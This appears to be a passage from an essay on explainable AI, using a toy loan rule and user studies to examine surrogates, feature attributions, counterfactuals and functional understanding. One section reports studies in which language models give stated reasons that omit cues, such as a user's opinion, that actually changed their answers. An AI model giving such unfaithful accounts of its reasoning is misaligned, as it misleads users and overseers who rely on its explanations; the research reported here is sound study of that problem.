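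Surrogates are only partly like the simplifications used in science. Physicists who simplify because they can't yet do the full calculation expect to put the detail back later, which would defeat the purpose of a surrogate. Other scientific simplifications keep only the factors that cause a phenomenon. A surrogate isn't guaranteed to do that, because an equally accurate one may use different features. Páez therefore judges a toy surrogate, like understanding, by what it enables a person to do.

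Páez argues that to understand a model as a whole, a person must know its main features and how combinations of them lead to outputs, and must be able to connect those inputs and outputs to things in the world. A toy surrogate can help with both if it approximates the original reasonably well and user studies have shown that people can follow it. Páez doesn't count even a small decision tree as a toy surrogate until it has been tested on people.

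His main example meets the requirement. Bastani and colleagues built a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes, then extracted a decision tree from it. They asked people to work out what would change a prediction and which groups of patients were at high risk. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. As one would expect, the tree was less accurate than the forest.

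Páez thinks that patients would gain the most from this tree. It shows, for example, that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco considerably changes how a patient is classified, and he suggests that patients could change their habits accordingly. The tree alone doesn't support that suggestion, because it imitates a model that found correlations in medical records. It can show a patient which factors affect the forest's classification, but not whether giving up smoking would prevent diabetes. Páez concedes later in the article that toy surrogates do not supply causal information and that someone would have to investigate the correlations they reveal. Doctors should explain this to patients when they give them the tree.

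Páez prefers such overviews to local explanations partly because local explanations are fragile. A tiny change to an input can produce a quite different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. But he admits that decision trees are fragile too. A small change in the training data can alter a question near the top of the tree, which changes everything below it. A patient who saw last year's tree and this year's might think the model had changed completely when it had changed very little.

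### Working out the whole from single cases

Feature attributions give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. A loan officer who reads enough of them can work out the weights in the loan rule but may miss the exception. Even if she meets an applicant with three missed payments, the attribution will only show her that missed payments counted for far more than usual, and she will have to decide whether this is a rule or an oddity.

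In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied how well people work out a whole model in this way. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website, where a random forest with seven features predicted each borrower's risk of default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests. Cells were red for features that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 per cent and blue for features that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could sort the table, load 16 new requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

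Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone. After exploring the table, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked in general, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after every stage. The online group also rated it at the start, when they had seen the predictions without colours.

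| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86. People had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's average rating ended lower than it was before they saw any explanation.

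Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think that one understands how something works until one has to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil, the psychologists who named the illusion, studied it with everyday devices. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing feel that they know how the parts work together. A coloured table of features encourages this mistake because it lists the parts without showing how they interact. Another suggested cause is that people can't easily tell what a complete explanation would look like, so they don't notice that theirs is incomplete.

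In the classic experiments, having to explain something was enough to weaken the illusion. In this study, that worked only with a moderator present, where 48 per cent of participants lowered their rating after writing their explanation. Online, 25 per cent did, and the group's average hardly changed. The moderated participants had spent much longer writing, nearly 11 minutes compared with less than 7 online. Asking people to explain a system to themselves may therefore do little unless they make a real effort. Ratings fell in both groups after participants saw their wrong answers, although some of that drop may be disappointment with a low score.

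The study can't show how much the colours helped people predict, because everyone had seen them before taking the test. It is more informative about how people went wrong. Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked for cells that broke the pattern, then changed one feature at a time on an invented borrower to see how the prediction changed. All six realised that features affected one another, but they often overestimated or underestimated the effect. When something surprised them, they tended to remember it as a little story, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had played a part. Some assumed that increasing a feature must always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

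In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested whether it helps to give people both global and local explanations of a system that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that counted most in a user's feed, and the local explanations gave two to four terms for a particular paper. In a first study of 30 researchers, half used the global and local versions in turn, and the other half had both at once. Those who had both at once were more confident that they could explain how the feed should change to suit them better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

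The second study, of another 30 researchers, used a slightly different self-rating and added two tests. Participants picked out the irrelevant papers in a feed and said which of three new papers the system would rank last. Neither the tests nor the ratings showed a significant difference between the versions. With one of the two feeds, people who had both explanations took longer to find the irrelevant papers than people who had only one. A follow-up with time limits found that no version led to clearly better accuracy.

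This is weak evidence against combining the two, because researchers can often judge a paper from its title and may not have needed any explanation. In Radensky and colleagues' first study, people who also had the overview opened local explanations less often than people who had only local explanations (2.7 times on average, compared with 9.3). The screen design may have caused part of this difference, since only the local version let people open several explanations at once. Still, a designer who offers both should check that people look at both.

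### How much to tell people

Kulesza and colleagues distinguish the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. If the bank explains its formula accurately but leaves out years in the job, the explanation is incomplete. If the bank says it refuses anyone with a missed payment, when it actually accepts some of them, the explanation is unsound.

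To see whether soundness or completeness matters more, the researchers gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight songs from a music recommender, with explanations on paper. The recommender first found 15 listeners with similar taste to pick artists, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed a surrogate, which was either one tree that imitated all 100 or a tree with a single feature. The most complete explanations included all 15 similar listeners and a flow chart of the whole process. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

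The researchers expected explanations with medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, but most people who received them scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were the most sound and the most complete, and only members of that group correctly described how the system chose songs. People given sound explanations of only part of the system kept returning to the complicated sheets about the trees, and many remained confused. The three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations came from the group given the single-feature surrogate, even though they also had the flow chart and the full list of listeners. One participant could not see why only loudness kept coming up.

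With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. Participants could also look back through the sheets as they talked, whereas the study by Bo and colleagues is about what people can keep in their heads.

One study compared four ways of explaining how an AI system priced houses from four features. The global explanation was one formula for all houses. The "subglobal" explanation had two formulas, one for houses under 2,500 square feet and one for larger houses. The incremental explanation gave the formula for smaller houses and then stated what to add for larger ones, with as few additions as possible. For example, each extra 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. The local explanation gave each house its own formula.

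Each of 160 online participants worked through 30 houses with one kind of explanation. For each house, they estimated the system's price from memory, estimated again with the explanation in view, and then saw the right answer. From memory, people who had learned the single formula missed by $270,100 on average, and everyone else by $172,600. With the explanation in view, the average errors fell to $145,100 and $66,000 respectively. The single formula was easy to use but approximated the system too poorly to predict its prices well. Local explanations worked as well as the two-part ones when people could see them. From memory, people who had learned from local explanations did worse on the larger houses than people who had learned from two-part ones.

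It is less clear whether teaching the second part as an addition is better. People with the incremental explanation were about as accurate as people with two separate formulas, and did not remember the numbers significantly better. They were faster, taking about 47 seconds per estimate instead of 56. The gain in accuracy comes from splitting the houses into two groups. Even these explanations may be too difficult for most people, since 336 of the 496 people who tried to take part failed the screening questions on how to read them.

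The loan rule can be split in the same way. A new loan officer can first learn the formula and the cut-off, and then the one exception, which is that applicants with three or more missed payments are always declined. That is the whole rule. For a model with dozens of exceptions, somebody has to choose which ones people must remember and which they can look up. An auditor with the documents on her desk can use a far more complete account than a loan officer on the phone with a customer.

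When a whole system is too much for anyone to remember, it may be enough to know where it is reliable. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to choose keywords identifying the online comments on which they would trust a model to detect abuse. When the model acted only on comments containing those keywords, a larger share of the comments it flagged were abusive than when it worked alone. Local and global explanations helped the workers find good keywords more efficiently. The workers learned something about the model's limits, which are part of global understanding, without learning how it reached its decisions.

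People who fail to gain a global understanding rarely say so. An auditor who learned the loan rule from the consultant's surrogate will be right about ordinary applicants, but just as confident about the applicants she gets wrong. A loan officer who pieced the rule together from single cases may give one feature as the whole reason for a decision, as a participant in the music study did when attributing a recommendation to loudness alone. People also fill gaps with features that the system doesn't have. All 17 participants in that study had a full list of the song features available to the recommender, yet each at some point credited it with using something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

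## Giving people local understanding

The bank has two main ways to explain to A why it refused her the loan. Feature attributions show how much each feature contributed to the decision, and counterfactual explanations show what change would have got her the loan. People who use a language model can also ask it for its reasons, which is convenient, but the answers are much harder to check.

### Feature attributions

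A feature raises or lowers a score relative to a starting point, usually the average. The bank's average applicant has an income of 5, half a missed payment and three years in the job, so she scores 10 − 1.5 + 3 = 11.5. Applicant A scored 5, and attributions divide the gap of 6.5 points among the three features.

The standard way to divide it comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to share out a payoff among players who had earned it together. For A, it has three steps:

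1. Start with the average applicant, swap in A's figures one feature at a time, and note how much the score changes with each swap.
2. Do the same for every possible order of the features. With three features, there are six orders.
3. Average the changes for each feature.

In the loan formula, each feature raises or lowers the score independently of the others, so all six orders give the same result. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between A's figure and the average.

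| Feature | Average | A | Weight × difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 4 | 2 × (4 − 5) | −2 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | −3 × (1 − 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 0 | 1 × (0 − 3) | −3 |

Adding the attributions to the average score gives A's score: 11.5 − 2 − 1.5 − 3 = 5. SHAP, a popular tool for computing or estimating Shapley attributions, can draw this as a chart showing how each feature raises or lowers the score. Collaris, Liang and colleagues note in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that such charts convey more than plain bars, including that the contributions add up, but may be harder to read.

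A learns from these numbers that, compared with the average applicant, being new in her job lowered her score the most. She doesn't learn the cut-off, so she can't tell whether 5 points was a near miss. She also can't tell how many points another year in the job would add, unless the bank gives her the averages, from which she could work out the weights.

The numbers would change if the bank compared A with a different group. Other applicants who are new in their jobs might average an income of 4 and half a missed payment, for a score of 6.5. Compared with them, A loses nothing for her income or her time in the job, and the missed payment accounts for the whole difference of 1.5 points. Both sets of attributions are correct, so the bank should say which group it used. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications,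 one participant wanted more insight into "how the weights were generated".

Attributions also depend on whether they describe the score or the decision. The same method works on the decision if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The bank would approve the average applicant, and it would still approve her if one or two of her figures were replaced with A's. It would refuse her only if all three were replaced, so each feature gets an equal attribution of −1/3. The missed payment therefore counts as much as the time in the job for the decision, although it counted only half as much for the score.

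The gap is wider for the applicant with an income of 10, three missed payments and no years in the job. The attributions for her score are +10, −7.5 and −3, which take it from 11.5 to 11, well above the cut-off. They are accurate, but they don't explain why the bank declined her, because the exception overrode the score. The attributions for the decision are −1 for missed payments and 0 for everything else. These would show her that missed payments decided the case, but not that the bank has a fixed limit. Neither version of A's attributions reveals the exception.

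### Counterfactual explanations

Any one of three changes would have got A the loan:

- an income of 5 instead of 4, for a score of 7
- one year in the job instead of none, for a score of 6
- no missed payment instead of one, for a score of 8

These changes answer her practical question, and she needs no weights or averages to understand them. She can dispute the missed payment if the bank recorded it wrongly, look for better pay, or wait a year. If a tool reports only the smallest change, she might hear only about the extra year and may never think of disputing the missed payment. There is also no obvious way to decide whether a year is a smaller change than a pay rise.

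The list doesn't show how much room for error each change leaves. A year in the job would bring A to exactly 6, so if her income slipped from 4 to 3.9 in the meantime, she would score 5.8 and the bank would decline her again. Without the missed payment, she would have 2 points to spare. She also can't tell from the list which feature lowered her score the most, or that an income of 4.5 would have been enough.

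None of the three changes involves the exception. If A waits a year and misses two more payments, the bank will decline her however much she earns. An explanation of her refusal can be complete without the exception, but she needs to know about it if she plans to reapply. The applicant with three missed payments would learn more, because one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. But she might think each missed payment carries a heavy penalty and not realise that there is a limit.

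The bank can close most of these gaps in a short letter. The letter would say that A scored 5 and needed 6, that any one of the three changes would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same, and that the bank declines anyone with three or more missed payments.

### What people read into an explanation

People often infer things from an accurate explanation that it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues) tested this with 200 online participants in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about a model that used health measurements to predict whether a person was at high risk of a chronic disease. Half were given a decision tree and half were given logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the loan rule does.

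Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different person and disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the features
- a counterfactual, such as that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

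For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false, so the correct answer for the other was always "impossible to infer". For example, the counterfactual shows what happens when glucose and BMI change together, but not how important either of them is.

On the settled statements, 85 per cent of participants were right with the map, 68 per cent with the bar chart, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. On the open statements, the best result was 39 per cent, with the counterfactual, so most people misjudged what they could conclude, whichever explanation they were given. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

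Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people over-interpret explanations. Someone confused by a counterfactual may well answer "cannot infer" to both kinds of statement, which is wrong for the settled ones and right for the open ones. This could explain why counterfactuals did poorly on the settled statements and best on the open ones. People who understood more of the settled statements did not do significantly better or worse on the open ones. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder.

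If A hears only that one more year in her job would have been enough, she may wrongly conclude that her time in the job mattered most. If she sees only the attributions for her score, she may decide that the missed payment, which has the smallest attribution, is not worth disputing, although removing it would have raised her score by more than either of the other two changes. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. The bank's letter would do both, but Xuan and colleagues did not test whether such notes work.

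In the experiment with the fictional lending website, people inferred false general rules from single cases. Xuan and colleagues found the opposite mistake too. Many participants used their bar chart, which described the whole model, to infer how a feature had affected one person.

In *Impact of Explanation Techniques and Representations on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI*, Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues (2025) compared three local techniques (attributions, rules and counterfactuals), each presented as a graphic or as text. The technique mainly affected how well people understood, while the format affected how confident they were. A designer who turns a text explanation into a chart may therefore change people's confidence without improving their understanding.

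### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary words, either by reasoning step by step before it answers (chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards. Both are local explanations because they concern one answer. But the model produces these reasons the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what led to the answer.

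Researchers can't check an explanation against the model's true reason, so many of them measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the first answer was correct.

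The usual test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and gives its reasons.
2. A reader sees the question and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to a related question.
3. A reader makes the same prediction with the reasons in view.
4. The researchers put the related question to the model and compare its answer with both predictions.

The gain is the accuracy with the reasons minus the accuracy without them. Subtracting is important because a reader can often guess the answer from general knowledge.

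Few recent studies have had people read the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without its reasons and then with them. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing the questions a second time may explain some of the rise in confidence, but the reasons clearly raised confidence far more than accuracy.

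The volunteers' notes help explain this. The volunteers predicted well when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Limpijankit and colleagues studied longer answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Readers can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so human annotators checked whether the items described as important in an explanation appeared in the model's answers to similar requests. For news summaries, 81 per cent of these items appeared when the model reasoned first and 89 per cent when it explained afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51 and 59 per cent.

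The news explanations also applied to a wider range of cases because they named general things such as the key event, while the medical ones depended on a particular set of symptoms. This makes the news result less impressive than it looks, since most readers would expect a summary to mention the key event even if the model had explained nothing, and the percentages do not measure how much the explanation added.

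### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most of the larger studies use other language models as readers, because they are cheaper than people. The broadest, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the two people in a pair differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers and predicted the answers.

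Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80 per cent of the time without the reasons and 85 per cent with them, they have gained 5 of a possible 20 points, a normalised gain of 25 per cent. The normalised gain for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 points. The reasons helped most on diabetes and least on moral dilemmas.

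However, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five readers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved. Both choices spared the women, and a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice incorrectly.

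A false prediction like this is good evidence that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that a stated reason is real, because any sensible explanation of the answer might help a reader just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues grouped the models into five families, such as GPT-5 and Gemma 3, and replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Readers' predictions still improved nearly as much. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. For the other families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

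Mayne and colleagues take this small advantage as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But a model could have this advantage without any access to what happened in a particular case. If it generally gives great weight to cholesterol, it may do so both when it diagnoses patients and when it writes explanations. Its explanations would then predict its answers slightly better than an outsider's would.

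Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that much of the benefit carries over between models. They gave three small models 1,204 pairs of questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted the answers. This table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
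| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The model's reason, given afterwards | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

The influential sentences and words are feature attributions, which the researchers found by altering parts of the passage and checking whether the answer changed. One such sentence helped the reader more than the model's own justification did. Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, but largely because it contained useful facts about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and still added 18 when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers.

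Researchers can test an explanation more directly by adding a cue to the question, such as the user's own opinion, and running the model with and without it. If the answer changes, the cue caused the change, and an honest explanation should mention it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen models. When the user's opinion had changed a moral judgement, the models almost never gave it as a reason. When a cue in a multiple-choice question had changed the answer, the smaller model mentioned the cue in 9 per cent of cases and the larger one in 38 per cent.

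Training can make models better at disclosing such cues. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that allowed another model to predict their answers. Readers improved by 35 points at telling whether a planted cue had changed an answer, but by only 2 points on ordinary related questions. The training also did not carry over to cues that counted against an answer, so a model trained to disclose one kind of influence may still leave out others.

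Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They trained two small models on the same records of how changes to a prompt had affected one of them. The model that the records described predicted these effects no better than the other, which is evidence against private self-knowledge. An earlier study with the same two models did find an advantage with planted cues, so the question is still open.

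Results from model readers may not hold for people. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, models that read the same kinds of explanations gained about 15 to 31 points on average, while people gained 2. Unlike the people, the models could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that both answered, a model reader agreed with the people only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

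Model readers can also fail to use an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a simpler model would classify texts. They chose texts so that the simpler model was right on half of them, so a reader who classified every text correctly would score 50 per cent. On several sets of texts, readers scored above 70 per cent with no explanation and no examples, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the simpler model. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. A small gain may therefore mean that the reader never used the explanation, even if a person could have learned something from it.

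The safest way to use a language model's stated reason is to treat it as a guess and test it. Karvonen and colleagues automated such tests for behaviour they found in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the maximum of its results. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. This test provides experimental support for a counterfactual explanation of the error. A complete investigation of this kind cost them one or two dollars.

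If a bank uses a language model to assess loans, it should test an explanation before giving it to an applicant. To check whether a missed payment was the reason for a rejection, the bank can remove it from the application and run the application again several times, because the model's answers can vary. If the model still declines the loan, the missed payment cannot be the whole explanation.

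## Giving people functional understanding

A clerk at the bank never sees the loan formula, but customers ask her every day whether it is worth applying. She can learn to answer them by finding out what the rule is for, watching the decisions that come back, and entering invented applicants to see what the system decides. Doing all this can make her fairly good at predicting the bank's decisions but still leave her confidently wrong about some customers.

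### What people can predict from a purpose

Suppose the bank tells a new clerk only that it wants to lend to people who will repay. She can guess that a high income helps and missed payments hurt, because she knows something about borrowers. But she can't guess the weights, and she has no reason to expect a fixed limit at three missed payments. Her guesses also assume that the rule works as intended. If a programmer had mistakenly typed a plus sign in front of the missed payments, the clerk would still predict refusals for people the bank was approving.

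Knowing a system's purpose stays useful when its workings change. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote the psychologist William James, who compared iron filings, which move towards a magnet and stop at whatever is in the way, with Romeo, who climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Anyone who knows what Romeo wants can predict where he will end up without knowing his route. Similarly, if the bank replaced its formula with a neural network that also picked out reliable borrowers, most of the clerk's expectations would still hold, but a colleague who had memorised the formula's weights would have to start again.

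Reasoning about purposes also seems to take less effort than reasoning about mechanisms. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld cite experiments in which adults who had to answer quickly were more willing to accept unscientific explanations about purpose, such as that water condenses to moisten the air. These explanations were false, and a clerk may just as easily accept a false explanation of why the bank asks for years in the job.

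People also carry functional explanations over to new cases. In the experiment with the speckled plants called narps, from *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014), people who said narps have speckles because the speckles attract butterflies generalised more to another plant that attracted butterflies. Everyone who read about narps had learned about both the gene and the butterflies, so differences in information can't explain this result. Mechanistic explanations were less strongly linked to generalising to plants that shared a mechanism.

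Páez infers from this work that functional understanding makes it easier for a user to conclude that similar inputs will produce similar decisions. The experiment does not quite support that, because its participants generalised between things with the same function, which need not have similar inputs. It also measured how willing people were to generalise, and nobody could check whether they were right because the plants were invented. A closer parallel would be a customer who knows that this bank's rule is for finding reliable borrowers and expects another bank's rule to treat her missed payment the same way, though it may not.

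### What people learn from watching decisions and changing inputs

After a few weeks, the clerk has seen these six decisions. She does not see the scores.

| Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Declined |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Declined |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Declined |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Declined |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 13 | Approved |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Approved |

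She concludes that the bank turns down low earners, which fits every case. Then applicant C comes in, with an income of 1, no missed payments and ten years in the job. The clerk expects a refusal, but C scores 2 − 0 + 10 = 12, twice the score needed, so the bank would approve her.

The low earners in the table were all new in their jobs, so their refusals could not show the clerk which of the two facts mattered. A hundred more cases like them would only have made her more confident. She will learn from the bank's decision that she was wrong only if C ignores her advice and applies anyway.

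Trying out inputs can also mislead her, because the decision shows only which side of the cut-off an applicant's score is on. She changes the years in the job from one to two for the applicant with an income of 1, and from three to none for the applicant with an income of 5. Each year adds a point, but neither change moves the score across the cut-off, so the first applicant is still refused and the second is still approved. Time in the job therefore appears to make no difference.

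This is one reason why generalisations from such trials have weak support, as Páez argues. A trial shows for certain only how the system treats one invented applicant. How far the result extends to others depends on facts the trial doesn't show, such as where the cut-off lies and whether the effect of one input depends on another. Larger changes help, because if the clerk had given ten years in the job, instead of two, to the applicant with an income of 1, she would have created applicant C and seen an approval. But she could still miss the exception unless she thought to try an applicant with a very high income and three missed payments.

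The bank can therefore teach the clerk more with a few well-chosen cases than with many ordinary ones. C is a good choice because her case separates the effect of income from that of time in the job. Another is the applicant with an income of 10 whom the bank declined for three missed payments.

### Which algorithms people can learn to predict

Some systems are much easier to predict than the loan rule, including some that are far more complicated. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

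- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind in that setting. On social media, people readily think of ranking posts by likes, but not by how many commas they contain.
- It is compact, meaning that people can hold its behaviour in mind as one idea. Likes, views and reposts can all go into the single idea of engagement.
- It is aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. An algorithm that ranks posts by how funny they are fails this condition for anyone who doesn't share its sense of humour, and so does one that makes many mistakes.

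The researchers tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. They didn't tell participants how the algorithms worked. Each person studied a feed of posts that one algorithm ranked very high or very low, practised on pairs of posts with feedback, and then predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher.

People were right 85 per cent of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 per cent for the other twenty, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent on the hardest of the five and 61.6 per cent on the easiest of the twenty. Meeting only one or two of the conditions did not clearly help. Complexity made much less difference. One of the five relied on GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality, while people did badly with an algorithm that only counted words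 such as "I" and "me".

The claim that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient is partly true by definition. Someone who thinks of the right idea, can hold it in mind and applies it exactly as the algorithm does would almost certainly predict the algorithm's output. The experiment does show that many people found the right idea from examples alone, in a session of about 20 minutes. But Popowski and colleagues themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they made some algorithms fail a condition by adding random noise, which nobody could have predicted however well they understood the algorithm. They also left out personalised feeds and feeds that change over time, the kinds most people use.

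Many participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. Only 133 of the 1,250 described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and for 125 of those, the algorithm met all three conditions. Another 8 per cent of participants got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, although their descriptions matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were almost always right because they ranked posts 15 to 17 days old lower, and age happened to correlate with pronoun use in that set of posts. By the definition used here, these two had some functional understanding, since they knew which inputs went with which outputs, but it would have been useless for a new set of posts.

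Expectations about social media also misled some people. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44 per cent thought it used them. When practice questions proved a simple theory wrong, some people kept it and added more features without working out how these combined. Such a theory can be made to fit almost any ranking afterwards, so it is hard to disprove and of little use for prediction. The clerk could do the same after C's approval by deciding that the bank looks at "income, and sometimes other things".

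In these terms, the idea behind the loan rule, that the bank lends to people who are likely to repay, is available and fairly compact. It is aligned only for some applicants. The clerk and the bank agree about high earners with clean records, but the bank counts C's ten years in her job far more heavily in her favor than the clerk does.

### Practice and first impressions

Using a system more does not reliably improve people's understanding of it. Gero and colleagues had 89 online participants play either five or ten rounds of the word-guessing game with the AI agent, then answer a survey about how the agent worked. Those who had played ten rounds understood it no better than those who had played five.

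Players who won more often had a more accurate picture of the agent. The researchers split the players at the median number of wins and compared how strongly each half agreed with statements about the agent. The less successful half agreed more with two false statements, that the agent remembered earlier rounds (an average rating of 4.4 against 3.6) and that it adjusted its hints after wrong guesses (4.6 against 3.9). Compared with the more successful half, they also thought the agent gave antonyms as hints more often. The two halves did not differ reliably in how much they thought it knew about particular topics.

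Understanding the agent may have helped people win, but the study can't rule out that winning shaped what they believed about the agent. Five extra rounds are also very little practice compared with months of using a system at work.

A smaller study, in which 11 people thought aloud as they played, shows how people can learn from practice. Players often changed their minds about the agent when they saw the target word after a confusing hint. Until then, some had assumed that an odd hint must make sense and that they were being stupid, while others had blamed the agent for reasonable hints. Surprises are therefore most useful to people who find out the right answer, but many users of AI systems never find out.

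The order in which people see a system succeed and fail also matters. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, gave 110 students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Everyone worked through the same rules, but some began with rules about things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and others with rules about things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

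Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first judged those strengths better but made more mistakes, probably because they relied on the tool too much. The order had no significant effect on how well students judged the weaknesses, perhaps because some weaknesses were hard to notice. When the tool missed something in a video, a student could find out only by watching the videos it had listed as not matching, and these usually outnumbered the matching ones.

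The students also predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to searches. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, whether or not they had seen explanations, and guessing would have given 50 per cent. But those who had seen explanations were more confident.

Nourani and colleagues suggest that training should start mainly with a system's strengths and include an occasional error with the reason for it, but they did not test this approach. For a loan officer who can overrule the bank's system, starting with the errors may be safer, because too much trust, but not too little, led to more mistakes in their experiment.

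### Predicting what a language model can do

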